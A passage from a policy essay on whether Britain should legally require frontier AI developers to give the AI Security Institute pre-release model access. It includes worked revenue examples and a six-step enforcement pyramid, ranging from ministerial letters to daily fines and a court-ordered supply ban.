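Smith attributes these delays to regulatory friction. But Britain had no law requiring frontier developers to submit models for testing, so such a law cannot explain the British figure. Data protection rules or a company's preference for launching at home first might explain it. The difference between Britain and the EU is 4 releases in every 100, which is at best a rough measure of how much more European regulation holds back releases. The figure counts short delays together with products that never arrived, and it cannot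 separate the effect of the AI Act from that of other European laws.

Reynolds's warning also covers two losses. British customers might be unable to buy a model, or AISI might lose the chance to test it early. A developer gives up revenue if it stops selling in Britain but much less if it stops giving AISI early access, so withholding access is the easier threat to carry out.

A poorly designed law could make AISI's access worse. Suppose a law requires four weeks of testing before a company can sell a model in Britain, and the model will earn £500 million worldwide in its first four weeks, including £20 million from Britain. Delaying the launch everywhere would postpone £500 million of revenue, while delaying it only in Britain would postpone £20 million, so the developer would probably delay only in Britain. AISI, which often sees models before they go on sale, would then be testing one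 that Americans were already using. During those four weeks, a criminal abroad could also use the model to attack a British hospital.

Parliament could avoid this by requiring any company that wants to sell a model in Britain to give AISI access before releasing it anywhere in the world. AISI could test the model while the company finished its own checks, so the company might not have to postpone its launch. A company that ignored the rule would have to wait longer to enter the British market.

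A foreign company with few assets in Britain can escape any penalty by leaving, so British law cannot make it bear a cost greater than the value of doing business there. If such a company expects £300 million in profit from Britain, it will leave rather than accept a rule that costs it £400 million. Britain has more influence over companies with valuable staff and offices there, such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. It would also have more influence if several countries adopted the same requirement.

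Reynolds told the BBC that no single country could pass such a law. Given the size of the British market, that is a reasonable objection to very costly rules, but a less convincing one to requiring a few weeks of access. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee is also seeking evidence on an international convention, which Britain could pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

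### A pyramid for a developer that refuses access

The following example applies the enforcement pyramid to a developer that plans to launch a frontier model in ten weeks and refuses to give it to AISI. Of the six steps, only the last two need a new Act of Parliament.

| Step | Who acts | Power used | Available in Britain today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request and discussion | AISI | None needed | Yes |
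| 2. Formal letter to the chief executive | The AI minister | None needed | Yes |
| 3. Public notice of the refusal | The AI minister | Ordinary government publication | Yes, but there is no regular register |
| 4. No new government contracts for the model | Government departments | Purchasing rules | Partly, as there is no general rule on testing |
| 5. Order to provide access, with daily fines | A regulator separate from AISI | New statute | No |
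| 6. Ban on supplying the model in Britain | The same regulator, with a court's approval | New statute | No |

In the first week, AISI asks for the model and tries to find out why the developer has refused. If the developer fears a leak, AISI could offer to run the tests on the developer's computers. If the developer's home government has asked it to wait, as happened during the 17-day suspension in 2026, ministers should raise this with that government.

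In the second week, the minister writes to the chief executive, setting a deadline and explaining what will follow. If the company misses the deadline, the minister publishes its name, the model and the date of the request.

Departments then refuse to buy the model until AISI has tested it. Existing purchasing law lets them set conditions relevant to a contract, and safety testing is relevant to a model that will handle tax records or medical advice.

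Under present law, Britain would have no planned responses left at this point, with perhaps six weeks until the launch. Ministers could still complain or ask allies for help, but nobody could order the company to provide the model. If the vendor-related directions became law, they would partly fill this gap by letting ministers keep the model out of some essential services when they found a risk to national security.

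With new legislation, the regulator would order access in the fifth week and fine the developer for each day it refused. The fines would have to total more than the developer gains by refusing. If launching without testers is worth £100 million to the developer, a fine of £1 million a day for 28 days would cost it only £28 million, so it would pay rather than give access. A fine of £5 million a day would cost £140 million, which is more than the refusal is worth but less than the £300 million the British market is worth in the earlier example.

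If the developer handed over the model in the sixth week, the fines would stop, departments could again consider buying it, and the regulator would update the public notice to say that the company had complied. If it still refused, the regulator would ask a court to ban the model's supply in Britain before launch day. The ban would last until AISI had received the model and had a fixed period to test it. Stopping a release because of what the tests found would require a separate power and an agreed standard of danger.

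The regulator needs to act faster when a developer plans to publish its model's weights, since nobody can recall published copies. It should be able to seek a ban as soon as the developer misses the deadline in the minister's letter. Even then, a British ban could do little if the developer published the weights from another country, since anyone in Britain could still download them.
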